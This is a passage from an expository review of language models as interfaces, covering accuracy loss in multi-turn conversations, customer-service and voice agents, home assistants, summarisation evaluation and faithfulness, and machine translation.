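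The researchers concede that having users give facts one at a time looks artificial, so they repeated the test on 31 instructions, cutting each into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and its smaller version did badly even with two pieces. The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people in some respects, since they never wandered off the subject and always supplied all the information in the end.

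Repeating the request helps somewhat. Over four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with everything in one message and 59.1 with the request spread over several. When the simulated user restated the whole request at the end, the score rose to 76.6. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* includes related advice from the researchers, which is to have the model summarise all the requests and start a new chat from the summary. The advice is sensible, but it gives users another technique to learn for an ordinary task.

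The Decoder also reports that Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss fell from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming.

In both rounds the users only added facts. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had users change their minds as well. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, switch to Brooklyn and then ask for a table there. After six such additions or changes, GPT 5.5's score fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent on school arithmetic and from 80 to 71 on database queries. On repairing real software, where the model can run the code and see what happens, its score fell only from 86 to 80, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86 to 84. But GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved none of the repair tasks when requests changed this way. GPT 5.1,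 for example, easily used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through the code.

Chen and colleagues published the most direct test of tool calls in September 2026. They used 414 of Laban's tasks, about a hundred of which require calls. Here are the results on those for the four models that had no trouble with a change of mind inside a single message:

| Correct tool calls, per cent | Whole task in one message | One message, with a change proposed and rejected | Task spread over messages | Spread over messages, with a change proposed and rejected |
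|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.1 | 98.1 | 37.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.2 | 94.2 | 37.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.5 | 88.5 | 41.3 | 33.7 |

Differences of two or three points here amount to two or three tasks. The fall from the second column to the third is much larger. Across all eight models and all four kinds of task, accuracy dropped from 91.7 per cent to 55.4. Two harmless clarifying questions lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points, and a proposal that the user then withdrew lowered it by 8.1. Chen and colleagues found that many of the new errors contained the rejected content, as if mentioning it had put it into effect. In the mother's case, this error would leave Sam's alarm at six even after she had remembered that there was no swimming this week.

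The tool-call figures may understate how well a live assistant would work, because Chen and colleagues score only the final reply. A model that made a correct call earlier and did not repeat it at the end would lose the point. Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model got the answer right, which is more forgiving, so differences between the two sets of figures are not evidence that models got better or worse between 2025 and 2026. The choice of models also matters, because four of Chen's eight have 27 billion parameters or fewer, and two of the others are "Flash" models, which companies build for speed and low cost.

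Letting a model look things up does not solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the comparison to questions that require several facts, with and without retrieval. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest of the models tested but still lost an average of 5.4 points when the question came in pieces. Part of the reason is that a fragmented question makes a poor search query, so the software fetches different documents.

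There are good signs that training can fix much of this tendency to get lost. The same models can do the tasks when they see them whole, so their behaviour there can be used to train them. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five small open models on their own behaviour in the single-message version, and concludes that this largely closes the gap when the problem is missing information. The test sets had only about 100 instructions per task, so the estimate is rough. Chen and colleagues trained four models in a similar way, using the version of the task that matched the user's final decision, and gained 10.8 points on average. In code, where companies have focused most of their work on long conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash already stayed at 85 per cent or above in every version.

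### Agents that serve customers

Setting an alarm takes one or two calls, but changing an airline booking can take a dozen, under rules that the customer doesn't know. The τ-bench family of tests, from the customer-service company Sierra, covers work of this kind. A language model plays a customer with a problem, and the model under test plays the agent. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the right state, so an agent that was polite but never issued a required refund fails.

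Ray and colleagues used 278 tasks set in a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In the text version, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85 per cent of them, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54 per cent. Almost all of that difference came from the airline and telephone company tasks, where GPT-4.1 completed 53 and 34 per cent. On the shop tasks it was five percentage points behind.

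A pass rate based on one attempt per task doesn't show how consistent an agent is, which matters a great deal for an interface. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks. If it always passes the same half, customers can learn what to use it for, and it will pass half the tasks three times in a row. If it has a 50 per cent chance on every attempt, it will pass a given task three times in a row only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and customers can't learn which tasks it will handle. τ-bench introduced a measure of this consistency, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of several runs. Researchers at Princeton who keep a separate leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, have stopped adding new models to it while they concentrate on measuring reliability. They also removed one agent in December 2025 after finding test questions among the worked examples that came with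 it, which shows that high scores on public tests need checking.

Guiding a person is harder for an agent than acting alone. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) note in *DuplexWorld* that success fell by 18 to 25 points when an extension of τ-bench gave the customer tools too, so that the agent had to talk the customer through part of the work.

### Models that work directly on speech

If a language model replaces only the middle of the old chain, between the speech recogniser and the synthetic voice, it still receives the recogniser's mistakes, such as "b b intro" for "Beat the Intro". A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound without a transcript in between. In principle it can use the tone of voice, consider two possible hearings of a word until the rest of the sentence makes clear which is right, and start answering sooner. It can also listen while it talks, which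 lets people interrupt.

Ray and colleagues tested three of these models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on the 278 service tasks. Synthetic voices played the callers over a simulated telephone line. With American accents and no noise, the models completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5 in text. With varied accents, traffic noise, coughs and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38 per cent.

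To separate the causes, the researchers added one difficulty at a time to the shop tasks. Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other people's talk by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between companies, with xAI's model dropping from 48 to 30 per cent and Google's from 45 to 44. The accents were generated by speech software, so the results are only indicative, but they suggest that whether the interface works for someone with a Scottish or Indian accent depends heavily on which company's model it uses.

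Direct models still mishear callers. Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that text models could do and attributed 26 failures to the agent mishearing words and 29 to faulty reasoning after it had heard correctly. Many calls failed at the start because the agent got the caller's name or email address wrong, even when the caller spelled it out. Ray and colleagues did not test a traditional chain on the same tasks, so the direct models may have misheard less than a chain would have.

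They did not react very fast either. On average, each took between 0.90 and 1.15 seconds to start answering, or to stop talking when the caller broke in, which is roughly the shortest wait the Kents could usually expect from their Echo. The quickest model, OpenAI's, was also the worst at ignoring sounds not meant for it, disregarding only 6 per cent of coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to somebody else in the room. xAI's model ignored 57 per cent, but it cut in before the caller had finished in 84 per cent of turns. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* presents a similar test of 20 systems, some chains and some direct. Bhosale and colleagues summarise it as finding that none was good at both the task and the conversation.

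Voice models have improved quickly since then. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best result rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast scored higher than GPT-4.1 did in text. Four months later, Bhosale and colleagues tested that model and four others on a harder set of tasks, using 3,825 simulated calls about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and walking routes through a city. Grok again came first, with 49 per cent. It reached the right final state in 78 per cent of its calls, but some of those calls failed stricter conditions, such as taking the right steps and telling the caller what they needed to hear. Across the five systems, doing too little work on a task was closely associated with failing it.

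### Alexa+, Gemini for Home and the new Siri

Setting timers and controlling lights involves no authentication or company rules, so service tests are a poor guide to how the household assistants perform. The evidence on those assistants comes mostly from reviews.

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, gradually gave American customers access from the following month, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. It has since added wider control of smart-home devices, more links to other companies' services and new ways to pay, according to *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026). The complaints concern basic functions that the old Alexa already had. Martin Thalberg, a German reviewer with several Echo devices, switched Alexa+ off in exasperation after a week, as he reports in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet*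 (2026). The old Alexa had often annoyed him too, because it was slow to understand, but he used it for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio, and he thinks Amazon spoiled exactly what used to work. *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) also links odd behaviour to recent software changes.

One annoyed reviewer proves little, but his reaction is easy to understand. Suppose a household gives ten commands a day. An assistant that gets 98 per cent of them right, the best single-message score for tool calls in Chen's table, fails about once every five days. At 99.9 per cent, it fails once in a hundred days. People who bought a loudspeaker to control their lights will notice that difference far more than a new ability to plan a dinner. A company could keep the old software for commands it matches exactly and pass everything else to the language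 model. The risk is that the old software will act on commands it should have passed on, since it sometimes matched a sentence to the wrong command with high confidence.

Google announced Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on its speakers and displays, in August 2025 and began early access in the United States that October. In December it postponed the end of Assistant on phones into 2026. *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports several faults in September 2026. Some routines that should have run after an alarm did nothing, lights with non-English names stopped responding to voice control, and users had new complaints about timers. Google said that it was working on the routines, looking into the timers and expected to fix the lights within 24 to 48 hours. Some routines also opened the wrong settings page, which sounds like a fault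 in ordinary software, so it would be unfair to blame the language model for all of these problems. The fault with the lights is more relevant here, because a system that accepts free phrasing ought to cope with a household that names its lamps in Polish or Turkish and gives commands in another language.

Apple took longest, promising a more capable Siri in June 2024, admitting in March 2025 that the work would take longer than expected, and releasing Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, cites the Apple executive Mike Rockwell on the delay. Early reviews were mostly favourable. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called the new Siri practical but plain, and Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, thought it was finally catching up with the promises of 2024. After a month with a test version, Viticci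 (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, judged it much better than the old Siri and likely to be a great success.

The closest thing to a count comes from the technology journalist David Pogue, who tried 125 requests. Christoffel (2026) reports on the trial in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, and the title suggests that most of the requests worked. Pogue's test shows that the new Siri accepts a wide range of requests, but not how often the same request works when repeated, which is what Thalberg cared about.

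## Summarising a text the user supplies

Summarising looks like the best case for the interface view, since the user supplies the facts. But a user who would notice an alarm set for the wrong time may never notice an error in a summary, because she asked for it to avoid reading the original.

### From picking sentences to describing a summary

The earliest summarising programs copied selected sentences from the text, a method researchers call extractive summarisation. One extractive program, SumBasic, favours sentences full of the document's most frequent words. TextRank and LexRank compare every sentence with every other and pick those that resemble many of the rest. These programs can't invent a fact, but they can select "He denied this" without the sentence that explains who he was and what he denied. They also can't merge a point spread over three paragraphs.

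Around 2020 the field moved to neural networks that write new sentences. Facebook's BART learned language by repairing text that researchers had damaged, and Google's PEGASUS learned by filling in sentences they had removed. Developers then trained these models further on hundreds of thousands of news articles, each paired with a summary. Few of those summaries had been written for training. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that one standard collection used the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail printed with their stories. Another, XSum, used the bold opening of BBC articles.

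The XSum dataset uses the first sentence of each news article as the summary and the remainder as the article. The first sentence often contains a name or a place that the rest takes for granted, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add details that are missing from its input. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave complete BBC articles to BRIO, then one of the best systems of this type, and about 30 per cent of its summaries were very poor. For a story about a delayed school campus, it wrote "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

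A model of this kind also had one style, learned from its training pairs. A user who wanted a longer summary, or one about a single person in the story, needed a developer to retrain the model on a new dataset. With GPT-3, the user could ask for these changes in the prompt. Goyal and colleagues gave it an article about a judge who had dismissed a lawsuit by Donald Trump and asked for a two-sentence summary, then for a brief one focusing on Alina Habba, one of his lawyers. GPT-3 followed both requests. In their main experiment, it produced the requested number of sentences 98 per cent of the time, and crowd workers preferred its keyword-focused summaries to those of a specially trained system 70 per cent of the time. With simple prompts, it often failed when asked to cover one aspect of a story.

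Control over length was also looser than the 98 per cent suggests. GPT-3's sentences on CNN stories averaged 23 words against BRIO's 16, so a user who asked for three sentences may have got a longer text than expected. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short summaries of scientific papers vary extremely in length and can be harder to read than the papers' own abstracts.

To find out what made plain requests work, Zhang and colleagues had people rate summaries by ten models, some with instruction tuning and some without. The largest untuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2.65 out of 5 for coherence on CNN and Daily Mail stories, while a tuned version with about 350 million parameters scored 4.02. Given an article about a £140,000 handbag, the large untuned model wrongly called it the most expensive in the world, then added a question about the article's main idea.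 But when the researchers gave the same model five worked examples, its coherence score rose to 3.95, and the share of its summaries that raters judged faithful rose from 76 to 99 per cent. The untuned model already had much of the ability, and instruction tuning let people use it by asking, which is good evidence for the weak claim about interfaces.

### Documents too long to read at once

A model can process only as much text at once as fits in its context window. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had a window of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words including the reply. Developers divide longer texts into pieces. In one method, the model summarises each piece separately and then summarises the summaries. In another, it reads the pieces in order and revises a running summary after each.

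Suppose a company uses software to summarise 60,000 words of monthly reports from a supplier. The software splits them into twenty pieces of 3,000 words, cuts each to 150 words, and condenses the resulting 3,000 words to 300. Every statement in the final version has been rewritten twice. If 97 per cent of statements come through each round intact, about 94 per cent come through both (0.97 × 0.97).

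When a model summarises material in pieces and then combines the summaries, it can lose details that matter only when seen together. If twenty reports each mention one late delivery near the end, the model may drop each mention as a minor point, and the final summary won't show that the supplier is always late. In a contract, a clause on page 4 may depend on an exception on page 61, so a faithful summary of page 4 alone can mislead the reader. Overlapping the pieces slightly prevents broken sentences but doesn't preserve connections between distant pages. A running summary keeps some of those connections, but the model has to decide what to keep from the early pages before it has seen the later ones.

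Context windows have since grown to several hundred thousand tokens, and in some models to a million, so most documents that people want summarised now fit whole. Software still often reads documents in fragments because that is cheaper and faster. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search the web and write reports with citations in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. GPT-5.6 Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. It opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent.

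### Measuring overlap with a human summary

For about two decades, researchers have graded machine summaries mainly with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Each score combines the share of the reference that appears in the summary with the share of the summary that appears in the reference. The two shares are equal when both texts have the same length.

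| Text | Wording (nine words each) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The court rejected the appeal and upheld the fine | | | |
| Summary A | The court upheld the appeal and rejected the fine | 100% | 75% | 78% |
| Summary B | Judges dismissed the company's challenge, so it must pay | 11% | 0% | 11% |

Summary A reverses the judgment but uses exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. Six of its eight pairs of adjacent words also match, and seven of its nine words appear in the same order as in the reference. Summary B is correct but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

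ROUGE remained in use because errors like A's are rare and tend to average out over hundreds of articles. The average still depends on the quality of the references. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings of systems by ROUGE-L with rankings by human raters, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, tau was 0.72 for relevance and 0.54 for faithfulness. On XSum it was −0.27 for faithfulness, meaning that systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful to the articles. The raters judged only 37 per cent of the XSum references faithful, against 97 per cent of the summaries by the best GPT-3 model.

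GPT-3 also scored lower on ROUGE because its summaries did not imitate newspaper summaries. Goyal and colleagues found that it scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L than the trained systems whose summaries people liked less. Researchers had previously assumed that a gap of 5 points or more reflected a difference people would notice.

### Checking a summary against its source

Summaries can also be evaluated with a preference test, in which raters see two or more and pick the best. This captures what readers like, including fluency and a convenient length, but a reader who has not studied the article may well like a summary that states a mistake confidently. Zhang and colleagues found that each of their raters had a stable preference, some for the model and some for human writers, so the average depended on who took part.

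To check a summary's faithfulness, a checker splits it into sentences or single claims and looks for support for each in the source. If four claims out of five have support, the summary scores 80 per cent. A wrong adjective lowers the score as much as a wrong dose unless the checker weights them differently. The score also doesn't reflect omissions, because the checker only looks at what the summary contains. A summary of a drug trial that covers the benefit and leaves out the side effects can score 100 per cent.

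Reading sources takes time, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. The best evidence on how well this works for summaries comes from *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), which compared judges with human raters on summaries of customer reviews in a dozen languages. GPT-4.1 agreed with people 91 per cent of the time on which of two systems was better overall. But the best judge agreed with them only about half the time on which of two individual summaries was better, or whether they were equal. GPT-4.1 also gave perfect marks to almost all the summaries from several systems. An LLM judge can therefore help a developer choose a model, but it is a poor guide for a user who wants to know whether a particular summary is right.

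Language models that judge summaries tend to favour their own output, longer answers, and answers in a particular position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tries to separate these biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports another, which depends on how much a machine's summary overlaps in wording with a human's, though its tests had only one human summary per text, each about 100 words long.

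*Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) tested four small open models as judges of summaries. When the researchers presented two identical summaries under different labels, the judges nearly always declined to choose, as they should. The researchers also paired summaries from language models with summaries from extractive programs such as TextRank, which pick sentences from the source text and so can't invent anything. Three of the judges chose the language model's summary 1,000 times out of 1,000 in every comparison. The fourth did so in all comparisons but one, where it chose the extractive summary 30 times. The researchers attribute this to better quality, which is probably most of the explanation, but a judge that never prefers the extractive summary may also be rewarding smooth prose.

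### Model summaries against human ones

Goyal and colleagues' 2022 study compared news summaries by three models: GPT-3, BRIO and T0. It included no summaries written by people, though it is often cited as the moment when machines caught up with human writers. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including the standard summarising datasets. The study used 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, published between March and June 2022, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. For each site, 60 people from that site's country picked the best and worst of the three summaries, with three people judging every article. Participants were given no definition of quality and chose according to what they would like to see while browsing. They overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries.

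Zhang and colleagues had already found that the old references were worse than most machine summaries, which made comparisons with them meaningless. A few months later, they set a human baseline by paying freelance writers to summarise 100 of the same articles. Raters judged the best GPT-3 model about as good as the freelancers overall, though the styles differed a lot, with the model mostly joining together phrases from the article and the writers paraphrasing. The articles were short news stories, whose opening paragraphs contain most of what matters, so the result does not show how the model would compare with people on long or technical documents.

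In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Van Veen and colleagues tested eight models on radiology reports, patients' questions, doctors' progress notes and conversations between doctor and patient. Ten physicians compared the best models' summaries with those of medical experts for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The physicians rated the model's summary better in 36 per cent of cases, equivalent in 45 per cent and worse in about one in five. The researchers had adapted the models to each task beforehand, so a doctor typing a plain request into a chatbot would not necessarily have done as well.

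More recent medical studies mostly find that summaries by models and by people get similar average scores. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for summaries of a specialist consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a Dutch academic hospital's April 2025 test of a tool built into its patient records. Eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both. The model's summaries were more concise and about as correct, but less complete.

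The clinicians also recorded whether they trusted each summary, and the gap was wider on this measure. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 85.3 per cent. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright, about 3 per cent. A median score does not reflect cases like those nine, but they matter more than the other 283 to a family doctor who relies on the discharge letter.

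### Findings that grow in the summary

Invented facts are the best-known failure, and omissions are the most common complaint about the Dutch tool. When language models summarise scientific papers, they also make an error that is harder to spot, which is to present a limited finding as a general one. Researchers publish more than 100 randomised trials a day, so Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, built a newsletter in which a language model summarises clinical trials for doctors.

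The most thorough study is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 of complete medical articles. Two specialists then marked whether each text contained a "generalised" conclusion, which could take any of these forms:

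- a claim about a whole category, without a number or limit, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, where a past tense would confine it to the people in the study
- a recommendation, where the source only described a result.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them independently and mostly agreed.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo at either of two weekly doses over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which left out the doses and the 26 weeks and added a claim of safety. Someone checking the summary sentence by sentence might still accept most of it.

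Across all models combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. The table shows how many more than 20 of each model's 100 summaries had one, first after a plain request and then after a prompt with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee did not try the second prompt on every model.

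| Extra generalised conclusions per 100 medical abstracts | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds overall and made things worse for every model in the last column except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have a rebound effect, like telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent, but people usually can't change that setting in a chatbot's ordinary window.

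To compare the models with people, the researchers used 100 full articles on clinical studies that medical experts had summarised for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries showed no statistically significant increase in generality over the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones.

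That figure is a ratio of odds, which looks larger than a ratio of shares when the outcome is common. The paper reports that Llama 3.3's summaries of abstracts had 39 times the originals' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. After a plain request, 89 of its summaries contained one, compared with 20 of the abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding baseline. University press offices have reasons to exaggerate, so a comparison with their releases might have come out differently.

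A more serious objection is that the study marked a conclusion as generalised even when a summary only changed "was associated with" to "is associated with", and many readers would see no difference between the two. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and they accept that some general statements are useful and well supported. Their figures therefore include many harmless departures from the source and overstate how often a summary would mislead a doctor. The gap between Llama and Claude is still informative, because the same rule applied to both.

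The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training models to be helpful is partly responsible, since the people who rate answers during training may favour confident statements over careful ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible cause. Language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 favoured reporting results in unquantified wording that the human participants clearly disliked.

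Singha Roy and colleagues came closest to repeating the test on the models of 2026, but used a different measure. They took the main conclusions from each report and had one software agent search the cited documents for support and another search them for limits and contrary findings. An LLM judge then scored each conclusion from 1, for an accurate account of the evidence, to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the conclusion was materially stronger than its sources. On one set of research questions, 27 per cent of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52 per cent by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent by Gemini Deep Research. Two people checked 73 of the judge's scores, and one of them confirmed 62 per cent of the scores of 3 or more, so the true rates are probably lower.

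Those systems found their own sources. In a second experiment, the researchers switched off web search and gave two models the full text of the documents they had cited earlier. In some prompts, the researchers also instructed the models to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence.

| Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence, per cent | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
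| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search, with instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents supplied | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12 | 25 |

Supplying the documents alone reduced overstatement only a little, which undermines the advice to paste in the source and trust the result. Supplying them and asking for calibrated conclusions removed more than half of the overstatements. This seems to contradict Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfires, but the models are newer and the instructions were different. These instructions covered how to handle evidence and scope, while the earlier prompt covered only what to avoid. The improved conclusions kept their main point and added the limits. For example, the original advice in one report was that protection for old knowledge in a learning system should never be permanent. With the documents and the instructions,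 the model listed permanent protection as one of several workable methods.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a related gap between GPT-6 Astra's judgments and its answers. Given 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, the model correctly judged 98 per cent of them to be unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers, which tended to overstate what related papers had established. When Zyskind had it check each cited paper separately and built the answer from those checks, the figure rose to 95 per cent. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps between judgment and answer, so better understanding of a text does not by itself produce a summary that conveys it.

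### Apple's notifications and the Australian regulator

In late 2024, Apple gave newer iPhones a feature that condensed a stack of alerts from one app into a line or two. In December the BBC complained about a summary, shown under its logo, that combined three of its alerts into one line. The first part falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The other two parts were accurate, so a check that counts claims would have scored the line 67 per cent. A summary of *New York Times* alerts said that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January 2025 a summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. He won it that evening, so the claim came true, but the summary had been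 unfaithful to its source.

On 16 January 2025 Apple paused its summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its software, and began showing other summaries in italics to set them apart from the original alerts.

News alerts are hard to summarise because editors have already cut them to the fewest words that make sense, and each depends on background that the reader is supposed to know. The model had to shorten them further without seeing the articles. The presentation made matters worse by putting a publisher's name on words the publisher had not written. Readers had also not asked for a summary of that particular story, so they had less reason to be wary than someone who pastes a document into a chatbot. They could tap to see the original alerts, but the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

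The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, ran a more careful trial in early 2024 with Amazon's cloud division. A language model and employees were each asked to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms, picking out mentions of the regulator, recommendations, and calls for more regulation, with page references. Assessors scored both sets without knowing that some came from a machine. The human summaries earned 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. Assessors thought the model's summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the submissions.

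This trial used Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, yet people still cite the trial as proof that AI is worse than humans at summarising. The regulator itself noted that the technology had moved on. The model also could not take in a submission of more than about 3,000 words at once, a severe handicap when the task is to find every mention of one organisation.

*Summarization of Narrative Clinical Data of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. It tested Llama 2 70B and its successors on doctors' notes. Llama 2 70B had a median accuracy of 2.0, significantly below the 3.0 for human writers. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters as the regulator's model, all had a median of 3.0. False statements were the most common error across the models, followed by omissions. The task was different from the regulator's,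 and raters agreed poorly on some qualities, so the study can't show how a current model would score on the five submissions, but it does make the 47 per cent a poor estimate of that score.

### Summaries in another language

A reader may need a summary of a text in a language she doesn't know, so the model has to translate as well as summarise. Kocmi and colleagues tested this by giving models a few reviews of one product or restaurant, often in several languages, and asking for a summary in one of 14 languages. A German shopper, for example, might want the gist of Swedish and English reviews of a Fleetwood Mac album. In 86 per cent of the examples, none of the reviews was in the language of the summary.

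People rated summaries by 17 models from 1 to 7 on four qualities, with results for 12 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 6.05, GPT-4.1 5.99 and Claude Sonnet 4 5.94. Small open models scored lower, down to 3.48 for Mistral 7B. The researchers left two European models out of the human ratings because the models often copied the reviews instead of summarising them. They left out another because it tended to write Polish when asked for Czech.

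Naturalness was the weakest quality overall. Some summaries left quotations untranslated, and others were in the wrong variety of the language. In Egyptian Arabic, only Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude averaged 5 or more. Japanese was the hardest language. The leading models scored close to 6 for faithfulness, but each model had only 18 summaries per language, the texts averaged 230 words, and a mistake about a restaurant does the reader little harm. Summarising a tenancy agreement would be a more demanding test.

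The raters knew English and the language of the summary. For reviews in any other language, they relied on English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they could also see the original text. Their judgments of faithfulness therefore depended partly on the accuracy of those translations.

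## Translating between languages

Translation, like summarising, starts from a given text, but here language models faced strong competition. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google Translate had been using neural networks for six years, and anyone could paste in a letter and get a serviceable translation in about a second. To be a great advance, a chatbot therefore has to translate better than the existing translation engines did or do something for the user that they couldn't.

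### Engines trained on paired sentences

A dedicated neural engine has two parts. The encoder takes in the source sentence and turns each token into a long list of numbers that reflects its use in that sentence, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The decoder then writes the translation token by token, as a language model does, but it uses the encoder's numbers as well as whatever it has already written. For a source sentence S and a translation of three tokens:

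P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | S) = P(t₁ | S) × P(t₂ | S, t₁) × P(t₃ | S, t₁, t₂)

Developers train both parts together on pairs of sentences, each an original and its human translation, and adjust the parameters to make the human translation more probable. An engine usually needs millions of pairs, which come from existing translations such as European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents and film subtitles. Where pairs are scarce, developers take ordinary text in the target language, machine-translate it into the source language, and train on the resulting pairs.

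Most of these engines translated one sentence at a time. "It was too heavy" becomes "Er war zu schwer" in German if "it" is a suitcase, and "Sie war zu schwer" if it is a bag. When the noun was in the previous sentence, the engine had no reliable way to choose the pronoun.

A chatbot's language model takes the source text, the request and any notes from the user in one context and generates the translation as the text that follows, without a separate encoder. The model has learned its languages mostly from ordinary writing, with some translations mixed in, so developers don't have to collect pairs of translated texts for every combination of languages.

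Collected translation pairs still help. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the main contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. All but one of the outside entries used a language model. Twenty-three of them trained the model further for translation, and only eight relied on prompts alone. New translation engines are therefore often language models with extra training.

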